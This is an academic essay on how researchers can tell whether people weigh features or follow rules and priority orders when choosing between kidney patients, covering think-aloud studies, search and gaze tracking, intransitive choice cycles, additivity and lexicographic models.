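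In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. On the same problems, the group thinking aloud solved 49 per cent and the other group 53 per cent, a difference close to statistical significance. Thinking aloud also increased the average time from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds. But the same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud did not make people switch to a very different method.

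A kidney choice has no correct answer, so researchers would have to compare the choices of people who talk with those of people who stay silent. The kidney interviews allow a crude comparison, because both shared pairs came from a survey that people answered without speaking. For both pairs, patient A's share was about seven points higher in the interviews than in the survey. With only twenty interviews, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and an effect two or three times as large could have gone undetected. Because the interviewer asked for reasons, most of the speech was also at Level 3, where Ericsson and Simon expected speaking to change thinking.

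### Rules are easier to say than weights

Even if speech is honest, accurate and harmless, it may mislead anyone who wants to know whether people weigh features or follow rules. A rule such as "ignore a difference of two years on the waiting list" fits into a sentence. But the weigher from the running example, for whom one dependent is worth eight years of life, would probably say something like "B gets more years, but A has someone to look after and has waited longer, so A." A tallier could say exactly the same. The weigher doesn't mention her exchange rates, and if she adds up the features without intermediate steps in short-term memory, she could not report the process even if she tried.

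Counts of what people say may therefore overstate how many follow rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has ten weighers and ten rule-followers, and that eight of the rule-followers but only three of the weighers describe how they decided in a way a coder can recognise. The coder would count eight rule-followers and three weighers, even though the group is evenly divided. The interview counts have a similar ratio, with eleven people who used a single feature and four who used points.

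Everyday language, by contrast, can make rule-following sound like weighing. People "weigh" their options, and one reason "outweighs" another. Someone who says she weighed dependents against years of life may mean only that she considered both before deciding by one. This probably affects general descriptions more than comments on a particular pair. If so, it would help explain why the kidney participants' comments on individual choices suggested rules, while their preferred description of their own strategy mentioned weights.

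The two biases need not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is for kidney choices. To find out, researchers could teach some people a set of weights and others a priority order, then ask both groups to think aloud as they applied them. Coders would read the transcripts without knowing which method each person had been taught. Researchers could use the coders' mistakes to roughly correct counts from untrained people, though untrained people might talk less clearly about methods they had not just learned.

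### Watching what people look up

Some methods don't require participants to speak. One is the information board, which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson did much to establish in decision research. It hides the values in a table until the participant uncovers them one at a time. In a computer version of the running example, the participant would click on a covered cell to learn that A has waited five years. The program would record which cells she opened, in what order and for how long.

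The order is supposed to give the process away. Someone who computes a score for each patient should look at all of A's features and then all of B's. Someone with a priority order should compare both patients on the most important feature and go on to the next only if she needs to. Researchers often summarise the order by an index:

search index = (p − f) / (p + f)

Here p is the number of moves between features of the same patient, and f is the number of moves between patients on the same feature. The index runs from −1, for search purely by feature, to +1, for search purely by patient.

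It is an imperfect guide, because a person can weigh features one row at a time. The weigher can take the difference between A and B on each row, multiply it by its weight and keep a running total:

(0.1 × −10) + (0.8 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) = 0.10

This is the same 0.10 by which A beat B when she scored each patient separately, but her search would now look like a rule-follower's. Conversely, somebody who rejects any patient with less than fifteen years to gain is following a rule, but might check the patients one at a time.

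The shape of the table also affects the index. In the running example, which has five rows and two patients, four of the nine other cells a person could open next belong to the same patient, one belongs to the same feature, and four change both and do not count. Someone who opened cells at random would therefore make, on average, four moves by patient for every move by feature, giving an index of about (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. A researcher who treated zero as neutral would mistake this random clicking for strong evidence of weighing.

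Cells that stay closed are better evidence. If a participant opens only the years of life for both patients and picks B, she can't have weighed the number of dependents in this pair, because she never learned it. An opened cell is weaker evidence, because she may look at a value and then disregard it. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* similarly favours recorded computer search for studying what information people acquire and thinking aloud for studying how they use it. When the two methods were combined, computer search tended to reduce what participants said about evaluating the information, although practice on the computer beforehand might remove this effect.

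### Following the eyes

Eye tracking leaves the whole table visible and records where a person looks. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) also used gaze to influence moral choices. A computer tracked participants' eyes as they considered two answers to a moral question, one of which it had randomly picked as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for long enough, the computer interrupted and asked for a decision. Participants chose the target more often than chance, although the experimenters had changed only when they were asked to decide.

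This would make gaze more than a by-product of moral choice, but the effect may be limited. In *Perceptual but not complex moral judgments can be biased by exploiting the dynamics of eye-gaze*, Newell and Le Pelley (2018) did not find the effect for complex moral judgments, so it is risky to infer a person's developing preference from her gaze when she compares two detailed patient profiles. Even a reliable effect would not show whether people weigh features or follow rules, because an interruption could come when a weigher's running total favours A or when a rule-follower has just seen that A wins on her most important feature.

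Response times need no speech either, but for repeated kidney choices they bear mainly on how difficult people find a pair.

### Think-aloud studies with hundreds of people

Researchers have hardly applied any of these methods to moral allocation. The closest example is the twenty kidney interviews. The cost of having people transcribe and code every recording used to be a good explanation for such small samples.

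Wurgaft and colleagues greatly reduced this work by using a language model. Their software transcribed the recordings, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a graph of the arithmetic steps the player had tried. Two of the researchers needed an average of eight hours and fifteen minutes to code 50 attempts by hand, a pace at which the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. The model coded the full set in less than two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than the two humans' graphs agreed with each other.

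Silence was still a problem at a larger scale. Software prompted participants to keep talking, but the researchers had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. If quick, intuitive choices produce the least speech, a kidney allocation study that discarded silent trials would lose many of the choices in which people had no steps to report.

Later work uses such transcripts to build theories as well as to describe behaviour. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) adds think-aloud data to the automated search for models of how people think. For kidney choices, such a search could in principle favour a model that accounts for both a person's words and her choices, much as Ericsson and Simon wanted.

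What people say about kidney allocation would be harder to code than what they say while solving arithmetic puzzles. When a player says "six times four", software can check whether those numbers were available and calculate the result. When a participant says that dependents matter more, the transcript doesn't show whether she gives them more weight or puts them earlier in a priority order. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to assume that players search through a series of steps, which is reasonable for a number puzzle but may not be for kidney choices. A coding scheme with categories for "used a rule" and "used weights", but none for "could be either", would force coders to pick one even when a statement fits both, and the data would then reflect the coders' choice.

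## Cutoffs, ignored differences and features that matter only in context

Participant P18 counted dependents as yes or no and dismissed a two-year gap on the waiting list. Both sound like thresholds, but they affect a model differently. Whether a patient has dependents is a fact about that patient alone, so a small change to the weighted model can represent it. A gap in waiting time depends on two patients, and someone who always ignores small gaps can make choices that no scoring of the patients will reproduce.

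### Cutoffs on a patient's own value

With the invented weights from the running example, having no dependents adds nothing to a patient's score, one dependent adds 0.8, two add 1.6, and so on in a straight line. Someone who counts dependents as yes or no replaces the line with a step, so that having none still adds nothing but having any number adds 0.8. Both are special cases of the additive model:

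score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function f turns a patient's value on one feature into points toward the score. Each f multiplies the value by a weight in the weighted model, but can have any shape in an additive model.

In the running example, where A has one dependent and B has none, the step changes nothing, and A still wins by 2.55 to 2.45. In the second interview comparison, A has two dependents and B has one, so both now get 0.8, and A's lead shrinks from 1.00 to 0.20 (4.05 against 3.85). P18's yes-or-no view requires this pattern, but the chooser still adds up the features in both pairs.

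Other cutoffs require lines with other shapes. Someone who thinks that ten years of life are enough would have a line that rises up to ten years and then stays flat. If someone pays attention to waiting time only after five years, her line would be flat up to five years and then rise.

The step also leaves the model compensatory, because eight extra years of life still make up for having no dependents. But it caps the value of dependents at eight years. If two patients have waited equally long, a patient with no dependents who would gain nine more years than a patient with six dependents now ranks higher. With the straight line, six dependents would have been worth 48 years.

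Keswani and colleagues write that using thresholds to dismiss features demonstrates non-linearity and violates the additivity assumption of linear models. For cutoffs on a patient's own value for a feature, they are right about non-linearity but wrong about additivity. Such a cutoff means that each further unit no longer adds the same amount, but the feature's contribution can still be added to the others. A later proof by Cousins and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, supports this distinction. They showed that if the effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each alone, and their more general requirements also hold, then each feature contributes through its own function and the contributions add up. That function can be a step or a straight line, so a model with this kind of cutoff can still be additive.

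### Cutoffs that exclude a patient

Some cutoffs seem to determine whether a patient is considered at all, not just how much a feature counts. In the interviews, P7 wanted patients to have problems such as smoking and drinking under some control "before we consider how to allocate kidneys." This sounds like a requirement, and no number of dependents or years of waiting could make up for failing it.

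Suppose a chooser cares whether a patient would gain at least five years of life. Patient C would gain four years, has three dependents and has waited ten years. Patient D would gain twenty years, has no dependents and has waited three years. If reaching five years adds 1 point to the score, and the other weights stay as before, C gets the kidney with 3.9 points to D's 1.45. If falling short of five years excludes a patient, D gets the kidney, and would still get it if C had ten dependents.

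In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of choice called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks an important aspect, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with further aspects until one option is left. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, give the example of someone looking for a home who first rules out any commute of more than thirty minutes, then any rent above $1,500 a month, and so on. They add that when only a few homes remain, she may switch from cutoffs to weighing the finalists in a compensatory way.

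In Tversky's theory, the order of the aspects can vary from one occasion to the next, with more valued aspects more likely to come up first. For two options, this leads to a formula that the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* trace to a 1962 book by Frank Restle:

P(A) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the total value of the aspects that A has and B lacks, and b is the total value of those that B has and A lacks. Shared aspects don't count, because they can't eliminate either patient. In the running example, suppose the chooser gives a value of 3 to having any dependents, 2 to having waited at least five years, and 4 to gaining at least fifteen years of life. Then P(A) = 5 / (5 + 4), or about 0.56. If B had also waited five years, P(A) would be 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.43.

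In each choice, this chooser eliminates one patient on a single aspect and never trades one feature against another. Yet over many choices, the probability of choosing A rises with every aspect in A's favour, much as it does for someone who weighs features. So even if choice probabilities respond smoothly to several features, the person may not be weighing them in any one choice.

Scoring patients can also produce the same choices as excluding those who miss a cutoff. If a patient's other features can never add more than 5 points, a 6-point penalty for missing the cutoff ranks that patient behind everyone who meets it. When only one patient in a pair meets the cutoff, a respondent would make the same choice whether she excluded the other patient or subtracted points. The two methods would give different results if neither patient met the cutoff, because a committee that excludes would give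 the kidney to neither of them. Respondents can't give that answer in a survey that makes them pick one of the two.

### Ignoring small differences

A difference threshold applies to the gap between two patients, not to either patient's value. Suppose a chooser considers years of life gained more important than dependents, but ignores gaps of five years or less and then goes by dependents. She compares these three patients, who are alike in everything else:

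| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

The four-year gap between X and Y is too small to count, so she chooses X, who has more dependents. She chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But the gap between X and Z is eight years, which is large enough to count, so she chooses Z. Her choices therefore form a cycle.

No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce this cycle, because X's score would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. This is true however the scores are calculated, whether with steps, curves or a neural network. Keswani and colleagues are therefore right that additivity fails for difference thresholds, at least for an additive model that scores each patient.

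Y differs from X exactly as Z differs from Y, by four more years and one fewer dependent. In a weighted model, any weights that put X ahead of Y therefore put Y ahead of Z by the same margin, and X ahead of Z by twice as much. With the invented weights, the model gives X a 60 per cent chance against Y and a 69 per cent chance against Z, so its strongest prediction is the only one of the three that is wrong.

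In a real allocation, the cycle would mean that the order of the comparisons decides who gets the kidney, though that order has no moral significance. If the chooser first compares X with Y and then compares the winner with Z, Z gets the kidney. If she starts with Y and Z, X gets it, and if she starts with X and Z, Y does.

Even so, ignoring small gaps can be sensible. Years of life gained is a forecast, and a difference of four years may be well within its error. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who knows that intelligence scores aren't perfectly reliable, so treats two candidates within three points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, a priority order in which a small difference on a higher feature counts as a tie. P4 used such a rule in the kidney interviews,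 considering dependents only if the years of life were close. If "close" means a gap below some fixed size, then for some sets of three patients, following P4's rule would mean choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Sorting patients into bands disregards many small gaps without causing this problem. If the chooser treated 10 to 14 years as one band and 15 to 19 as the next, X would still beat Y on dependents, but Z would beat both. Bands are cutoffs on each patient's own value, so they can't produce a cycle. Their drawback is that 14 and 15 years fall into different bands, while 10 and 14 count as equal. Interview remarks do not always show which method someone has in mind. P3 and P6 wanted age to count only against patients who were much older than others, which could mean a fixed age limit or a large gap between the two patients.

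### Cycles without ignoring anything

A person who takes every difference into account can still make circular choices, preferring patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky considered people who compare two patients feature by feature, turn each difference into an advantage for one of them, and add up the advantages. This gives the same answer as scoring the patients separately if each advantage is proportional to the difference, but otherwise it may not.

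Suppose a chooser counts each extra dependent as an advantage of 0.8, and extra years of life as an advantage of 0.03 times the square of the number of years, because she cares disproportionately about large gaps. A gap of four years is then worth 0.48, less than one dependent, so X beats Y and Y beats Z. A gap of eight years is worth 1.92, more than the 1.6 for two dependents, so Z beats X. Her choices form a cycle even though she weighs both features and more of one can always make up for less of the other.

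Tversky proved that when options have three or more features, cycles are impossible for such choosers only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. With two features, the advantages can follow a curve, but it has to be the same curve for both features, apart from a change of units. Both results assume that larger differences always give larger advantages, without jumps.

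Tallying is a more extreme case, because any difference counts as one point, whatever its size. Suppose J would gain twenty years of life, has one dependent and has waited three years; K would gain fifteen, has none and has waited seven; and L would gain ten, has two and has waited five. J beats K on years of life and dependents, K beats L on years of life and waiting time, and L beats J on dependents and waiting time, so the choices form a cycle. We can therefore conclude from a cycle that a person does not score each patient separately, but not that she ignores small differences or refuses to trade features against one another.

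### Whether people go in circles

Tversky tried to produce cycles in the laboratory, first with five gambles. Their prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes.

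Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each made every comparison twenty times. In all four neighbouring pairs, one participant chose the gamble with the larger prize between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. The violations were statistically significant for five people by Tversky's test.

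Afterwards, one participant accurately described the rule he had followed. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In another group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky increased the differences in the chance of winning.

Tversky's second experiment was more like a kidney choice. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between college applicants using their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. After a first session, he kept 15 students, estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability each of them ignored, and gave them new applicants whose scores were spaced to match that estimate. The students' choices formed a cycle in 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants. The expected figure was 19.9 per cent if their underlying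 preferences were transitive and 30.2 per cent if they followed the semiorder. However, the instructions came close to suggesting the rule, because they said that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied that they could be.

Because Tversky selected both the people and the options, his experiments could show that cycles occur but not how often. The main objection is that he may not have found any. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can look intransitive when researchers combine answers from different moments. For example, somebody might rank three patients in the order X, Y, Z on a third of days, Y, Z, X on another third and Z, X,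 Y on the rest. Her ranking is transitive every day, but her combined answers form a cycle because she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X on two days out of three each.

Their alternative is a model in which every answer comes from some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change between answers. It isn't so flexible that it fits everything. Whenever a ranking has X above Y and Y above Z, it also has X above Z, so the probabilities must satisfy

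P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

Someone who chooses X over Y 90 per cent of the time, and Y over Z equally often, must choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. This follows from a limit of 1 on the sum of the first two rates minus the third. A chooser who always followed the five-year rule would choose X over Y and Y over Z every time but never X over Z, which gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

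For Tversky's participant with the 15 per cent, the inequality for the $5.00, $4.25 and $4.00 gambles gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. This is above the limit, but with only twenty repetitions the excess could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such inequalities together, the p-value for this participant was 0.34. Only one of the eight participants violated them significantly, and another was borderline. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people and found significant violations in four, about as many as expected by chance.

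Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the gamble experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone, and added two further sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets significantly violated the model, both from the same student, who may really have had circular preferences. The other 17 students' results are good evidence against a firm rule like the five-year rule, at least for gambles. Birnbaum (2010) reached a similar conclusion using different tests, finding that few people's choices between gambles were compatible with any lexicographic semiorder.

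The evidence is weaker against the idea that people ignore small gaps but vary in what they consider small. Suppose a chooser comparing X, Y and Z ignores the four-year gaps but not the eight-year gap on 30 per cent of days, all the gaps on another 30 per cent, and none on the remaining 40 per cent. She then chooses X over Y 60 per cent of the time, Y over Z 60 per cent, and X over Z 30 per cent. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, so her answers fit the model of changing transitive rankings, even though her preferences form a cycle on 30 per cent of days. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but prefer the simpler model.

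These experiments do not show whether people's choices between kidney patients form cycles. An ordinary survey would be unlikely to reveal a cycle, because one appears only if some gaps between patients are below the threshold for what a respondent considers small and others are above it. Researchers would have to estimate that threshold for each person, as Tversky did with the applicants, and then repeat a few well-chosen pairs many times.

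If researchers did find cycles, it would be unclear whether a model of somebody's moral judgment should reproduce them. Most of Tversky's participants said that people should be transitive. But one student, who had at first thought his cycles were a mistake, called the rule behind them "a reasonable way to make choices." Tversky doubted that such choices were necessarily irrational. A simple rule saves effort and may usually come close to what a person would choose after considering everything. His experiments had used options designed to make the rule fail.

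### Features that matter only in context

P2 and P11 described a feature interaction in the kidney interviews when they said that only young dependents should count. In terms of the invented weights, dependents would add these amounts to a patient's score:

| | Grown-up dependents | Young dependents |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Two dependents | 0 | 1.6 |

No sum of separate contributions from the number of dependents and their age can produce this table. In such a sum, going from one dependent to two would add the same amount in both columns, but here it adds nothing in the left column and 0.8 in the right.

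The argument holds whatever the particular numbers are. Suppose that, other things being equal, a chooser is indifferent between a patient with one grown-up dependent and a patient with two, but favours a patient with two young children over a patient with one. Her indifference implies that one dependent and two make the same contribution, so she should also be indifferent between the patients with young children.

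Changing the scale of the scores removes some apparent interactions. If a chooser multiplied years of life by number of dependents, each extra year would add more to the score of a patient with three dependents than to that of a patient with one. But as long as both numbers are above zero, adding their logarithms ranks all patients in the same order. No change of scale can remove the interaction in the table, where the chooser is indifferent in one column but not in the other.

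When features interact within one patient's profile, the chooser can still give each patient a single score, so these interactions do not lead to cycles as difference thresholds can. Cousins and colleagues account for the interactions by grouping patients by one or more features and using a separate additive model for each group. For example, features could contribute differently to the scores of patients with young dependents and those whose dependents are grown up. The model fitted to one survey participant's answers gave weight to years of life only for patients without dependents.

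A different list of features can also remove an interaction. If the profile gave the number of young dependents as a single feature, P2 and P11 could add it to everything else. So whether a person's judgment is additive depends on which features she was judging.

### Whether moral considerations add up

Philosophers have had a related debate about morality itself. To test whether a factor matters morally, they often compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, who had planned to do the same, watches his cousin drown by accident and does nothing. If the two men seem equally bad, one might conclude that killing is never in itself worse than letting die.

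Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this a contrast argument and objects to its assumption that each factor contributes independently of the others and that the contributions add up. If that assumption is false, a factor could make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. For instance, someone might think that killing is usually much worse than letting die, but that killing an attacker in self-defence is as permissible as letting him die. Someone who looked only at self-defence cases would then wrongly conclude that the distinction never matters.

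A researcher could make the same mistake with kidney patients by showing P2 two patients who differ only in that one has one grown-up dependent and the other has two, finding that P2 is indifferent, and concluding that P2 gives no weight to the number of dependents. The left column of the table supports this conclusion, but the right column refutes it. Kagan's argument is about what makes an act right or wrong, however, so whether or not it is correct, it doesn't establish whether people add up separate contributions when they choose.

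Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's overall value is always the sum of the values of its good and bad features. He assumes that some things are the ultimate bearers of value, which helps answer apparent counterexamples. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions a knife and fork, which are very useful together although either alone is of limited use. A defender of additivity can reply that cutlery has no ultimate value and is good only as a means to something else, such as a pleasant meal. Similarly, having dependents may matter only because a child would suffer from losing a parent. If so, a grown-up dependent adds little because they would suffer less, and the amounts of suffering could still add up.

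This reply may defend additivity as a view about morality, but it doesn't help a weighted model of a survey. A respondent sees the number of dependents, not how much a child would suffer, and the same number can stand for very different amounts of suffering. The reply is also too easy if its defenders may redescribe features however they like, because they could treat a patient's whole profile as a single feature and any ranking of patients would count as additive.

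## Priority orders and single decisive features

In an additive model, a feature can contribute to the score of every patient who has it. Under a strict priority order, most features have no influence most of the time, because a higher-ranked feature has already decided the choice. In the kidney interviews, P4 described something close to such an order, with years of life first and dependents second.

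To define lexical priority exactly, number the features from most to least important, and write Aₖ and Bₖ for the two patients' values on feature k, with higher values better. The chooser prefers A to B if there is some feature k for which

Aₖ > Bₖ, and Aⱼ = Bⱼ for every feature j before k

Kohli and Jedidi (2007) apply this definition to shoppers in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*. If both patients in the running example would gain twenty years, a chooser who puts years of life first would then compare dependents and choose A.

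The definition is so strict that a patient who would gain twenty years and one day takes priority over one who would gain twenty years, even if the second patient supports five children and has waited a decade longer. Few people would accept this, which may be why P4 moved on to considering dependents whenever the years of life were close.

### Large weights and orders with exceptions

Someone who gives one feature a very large weight may sound as if she has a priority order. Suppose she considers only years of life and dependents, and values one year as much as three dependents. In the running example, B's ten extra years are worth thirty dependents to her, so she chooses B unless A has more than thirty. No survey would include such a patient, so she could truthfully report that years of life decided every comparison she saw with a gap of at least ten years.

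To test whether a chooser strictly ranks years of life above dependents, a researcher should shrink the gap in years instead of adding dependents. When B would gain only one more year than A, this chooser switches to A once A has four more dependents than B, whereas someone with a strict order would still choose B however many dependents A had.

A priority order can have exceptions, such as P3's exception for patients who are close to death. It is still a priority order if the chooser can list the exceptions in advance and put them at the top of the order. But if an exception depends on how long the other patient has waited, the chooser is trading one feature against another.

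### Take-the-best

Psychologists often discuss priority orders together with take-the-best, a heuristic for making guesses that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). Their main example was guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The guesser checks cues one at a time, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the most valid cue. When she finds a cue that only one of the cities has, she guesses that this city has more inhabitants and ignores the remaining cues.

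A cue's validity is the proportion of correct guesses it gives when it distinguishes between the two cities:

validity = correct guesses / (correct guesses + wrong guesses)

If exactly one city in each of 100 pairs has a team, and that city is the larger one in 87 of the pairs, the cue's validity is 0.87. In computer simulations, take-the-best was about as accurate as multiple regression, which weighs all the cues. *One-Reason Decision Making* (2008) calls the rule for ordering the cues fast and robust, and notes that the guesser does not try to calculate the best point to stop searching.

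Take-the-best has the same structure as lexical priority, but it is used for questions of fact. It orders cues by how well they predict the answer, whereas a chooser who puts years of life before dependents ranks them by what she thinks matters more. Take-the-best is also a theory of how people search for information, in which they stop at the first cue that distinguishes the options. Someone who reads a patient's whole profile and then decides by years of life alone has a priority order but has not used take-the-best.

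A person may make a factual inference and a moral judgment in the same decision. Eight of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed treated age as a proxy for how much longer a patient would live after a kidney transplant. Someone who reasons this way infers from age that the younger patient will gain more years, and judges that the extra years are a reason to give that patient the kidney. Later medical records could show that the inference was wrong, but they can't test the moral judgment.

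### When weights give the same choices as a priority order

A weighted model can reproduce a priority order exactly if each feature has a limited range and its values are a minimum distance apart. The weights have to be such that the smallest possible advantage on a feature is worth more than the largest possible advantages on all lower features combined. In symbols, for every feature k except the last,

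wₖ × sₖ > (wₖ₊₁ × rₖ₊₁) + … + (wₙ × rₙ)

where w is a feature's weight, s is the smallest step between two of its values, and r is its full range. Kohli and Jedidi proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

Martignon and Hoffrage had earlier proved the case where every feature is a yes-or-no question. Steps and ranges are then all 1, so each weight only has to exceed the sum of the weights after it, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Ordinary numbers work similarly. Any number from 300 to 399 is larger than any from 200 to 299 because the tens and units can't make up a difference of one in the hundreds.

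For kidney patients, suppose that years of life come first, dependents second and waiting time third. The following weights satisfy the condition:

| Feature | Weight per unit | Value of the smallest step | Value of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained, in steps of at least 5 | 5.5 | 27.5 | not needed |
| Dependents, from 0 to 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Waiting time, over a range of 6 years | 1 | not needed | 6 |

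One dependent is worth 7 points, more than the 6 points for the longest possible difference in waiting time. Five years of life are worth 27.5 points, more than the 27 points for three dependents and six years of waiting combined. In the running example, A scores 55 + 7 + 5 = 67 and B scores 110 + 0 + 3 = 113, so B wins, as it does under the priority order.

The weight per dependent is larger than the weight per year of life, although years of life have absolute priority, so ranking the features by these weights would give the wrong order. Many other sets of weights would produce the same choices. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, for example, one dependent would appear to be worth a tenth of a year of life instead of about a year and a quarter. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against reading such weights as measures of how much each feature is worth.

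The weights also stop matching the priority order outside the range for which they were chosen. If two patients could differ by four years of life, B's advantage would be worth 22 points, and A could score higher than B with three more dependents and six more years of waiting. If waiting times could differ by eight years, that difference could outweigh one dependent. A survey with only a few widely spaced values for each feature may therefore fail to distinguish someone who weighs features from someone who follows a priority order, however many pairs it includes.

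Under the logistic choice rule, the weights must be large, as well as in suitable ratios, to imitate a priority order closely. In the closest case, B leads by only 0.5, so the rule gives B a 62 per cent chance of being chosen, while someone with a firm priority order would choose B every time. Multiplying all three weights by ten raises B's chance to 99.3 per cent.

The weights that researchers fit to such choices may look quite different from the table. Kohli and Jedidi simulated people with priority orders, added some errors to their answers and applied a standard fitting method. In most cases it gave a weight of zero to every feature but one. Someone reading those weights would conclude that the simulated people ignored the other features, when they had used them to break ties.

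### Why no score works on a continuous scale

If features vary continuously, there is no smallest step, so the weights can't meet the condition. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved the stronger result that no way of giving each patient a single number can reproduce a priority order over two continuous features.

The proof assumes that such a score exists and derives a contradiction. For every possible gain in years of life, there could be two patients who would both gain that amount, one who has waited one year and one who has waited two years. The patient who has waited longer must have the higher score, so there is a gap between their scores. Two patients who would gain more years must both score higher than this pair, since years of life come first. The gap between their scores therefore lies entirely above the first gap, so no two gaps overlap.

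Between any two different numbers there is a fraction. If the score existed, each gap would therefore contain a fraction that is in no other gap, and every possible gain in years of life could be paired with its own fraction. But the fractions can be written in a list, and Georg Cantor had shown that no list can contain all the points on a continuous scale. There are too few fractions for each gain to have its own, so the score can't exist.

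This has little direct effect on surveys, which use whole years or other rounded values, but the weights needed to imitate a priority order become more unnatural as the values get finer. If the survey above gave years of life to the nearest day, one day would have to be worth more than 27 points. A year would then be worth more than 9,855 points, or over 1,400 dependents. A chooser who weighs features would never have such weights, so in a survey with fine enough steps they would be a sign of a priority order.

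### How often people use priority orders

Kohli and Jedidi looked for priority orders in people's evaluations of sixteen hypothetical notebook computers, which differed in speed, memory, brand, price and hard drive. Only one person in five used a strict order. The share rose to two-thirds when the researchers allowed two variations.

In one variation, a person may treat some values of a feature as equal. One participant ranked computers by speed, then memory, then brand, but liked Dell and Compaq equally and preferred either to an unbranded machine. In the other variation, a feature can appear at several places in the order. Another participant put every Dell computer first, then went by price, and then preferred Compaq to an unbranded machine. Someone choosing between kidney patients might similarly consider first whether a patient has any dependents, then years of life, and then the number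 of dependents.

More flexible rules fit more rankings, so some of the increase from one-fifth to two-thirds may reflect that flexibility rather than how people decide. Ranking computers is also very different from allocating kidneys. However, Kohli and Jedidi mention a study by Drolet and Luce which found that consumers use priority orders when they have emotional reasons to avoid trade-offs, and choosing between two patients gives people many such reasons.

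### Choosing between options that a person has called equal

Experiments that measure the same preference in two ways give better evidence that one feature can dominate a difficult choice. In a matching task, participants see two options with one number missing and fill in the value that would make the options equally good. In a choice task, they pick one of the options. Slovic (1975) asked people to compare baseball players, one with a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs and the other with an average of .287. Participants wrote down how many home runs would make the second player as valuable as the first. When they later chose between players they had made equal, they tended to pick the one with the better batting average, which was the more important statistic.

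*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) describes the prominence effect, in which the more important feature counts for more in choice than in matching. In one problem, a road-safety programme would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, while another would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the first programme. Among people who instead filled in a missing cost to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4 per cent gave an answer that implied a preference for the first.

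*Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to medical projects. A participant might say that treating 150 adults was exactly as good as treating 100 children. Later she had to choose between those two projects. The researchers told participants to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive, and in the second study gave them a random number generator.

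In the first study, 1,007 people at two Swedish universities did the matching task, and 151 of them completed the choice task at least a month later. The second study was online and used US participants, who chose straight after matching. Its results, based on the 435 people who remained after exclusions, were as follows:

| Side that most people chose | Share who matched the projects at equal numbers | Of these, share who chose that side | Of those who had valued that side more, share who chose it although it helped fewer |
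|---|---|---|---|
| Children over adults | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Women over men | 95% | 82% | 60% (of 15 people) |
| Other patients over smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 74% |
| Own country over another country | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Existing over future patients | 15% | 98% | 82% |
| No risk of side effects over a small risk | 26% | 97% | 59% |

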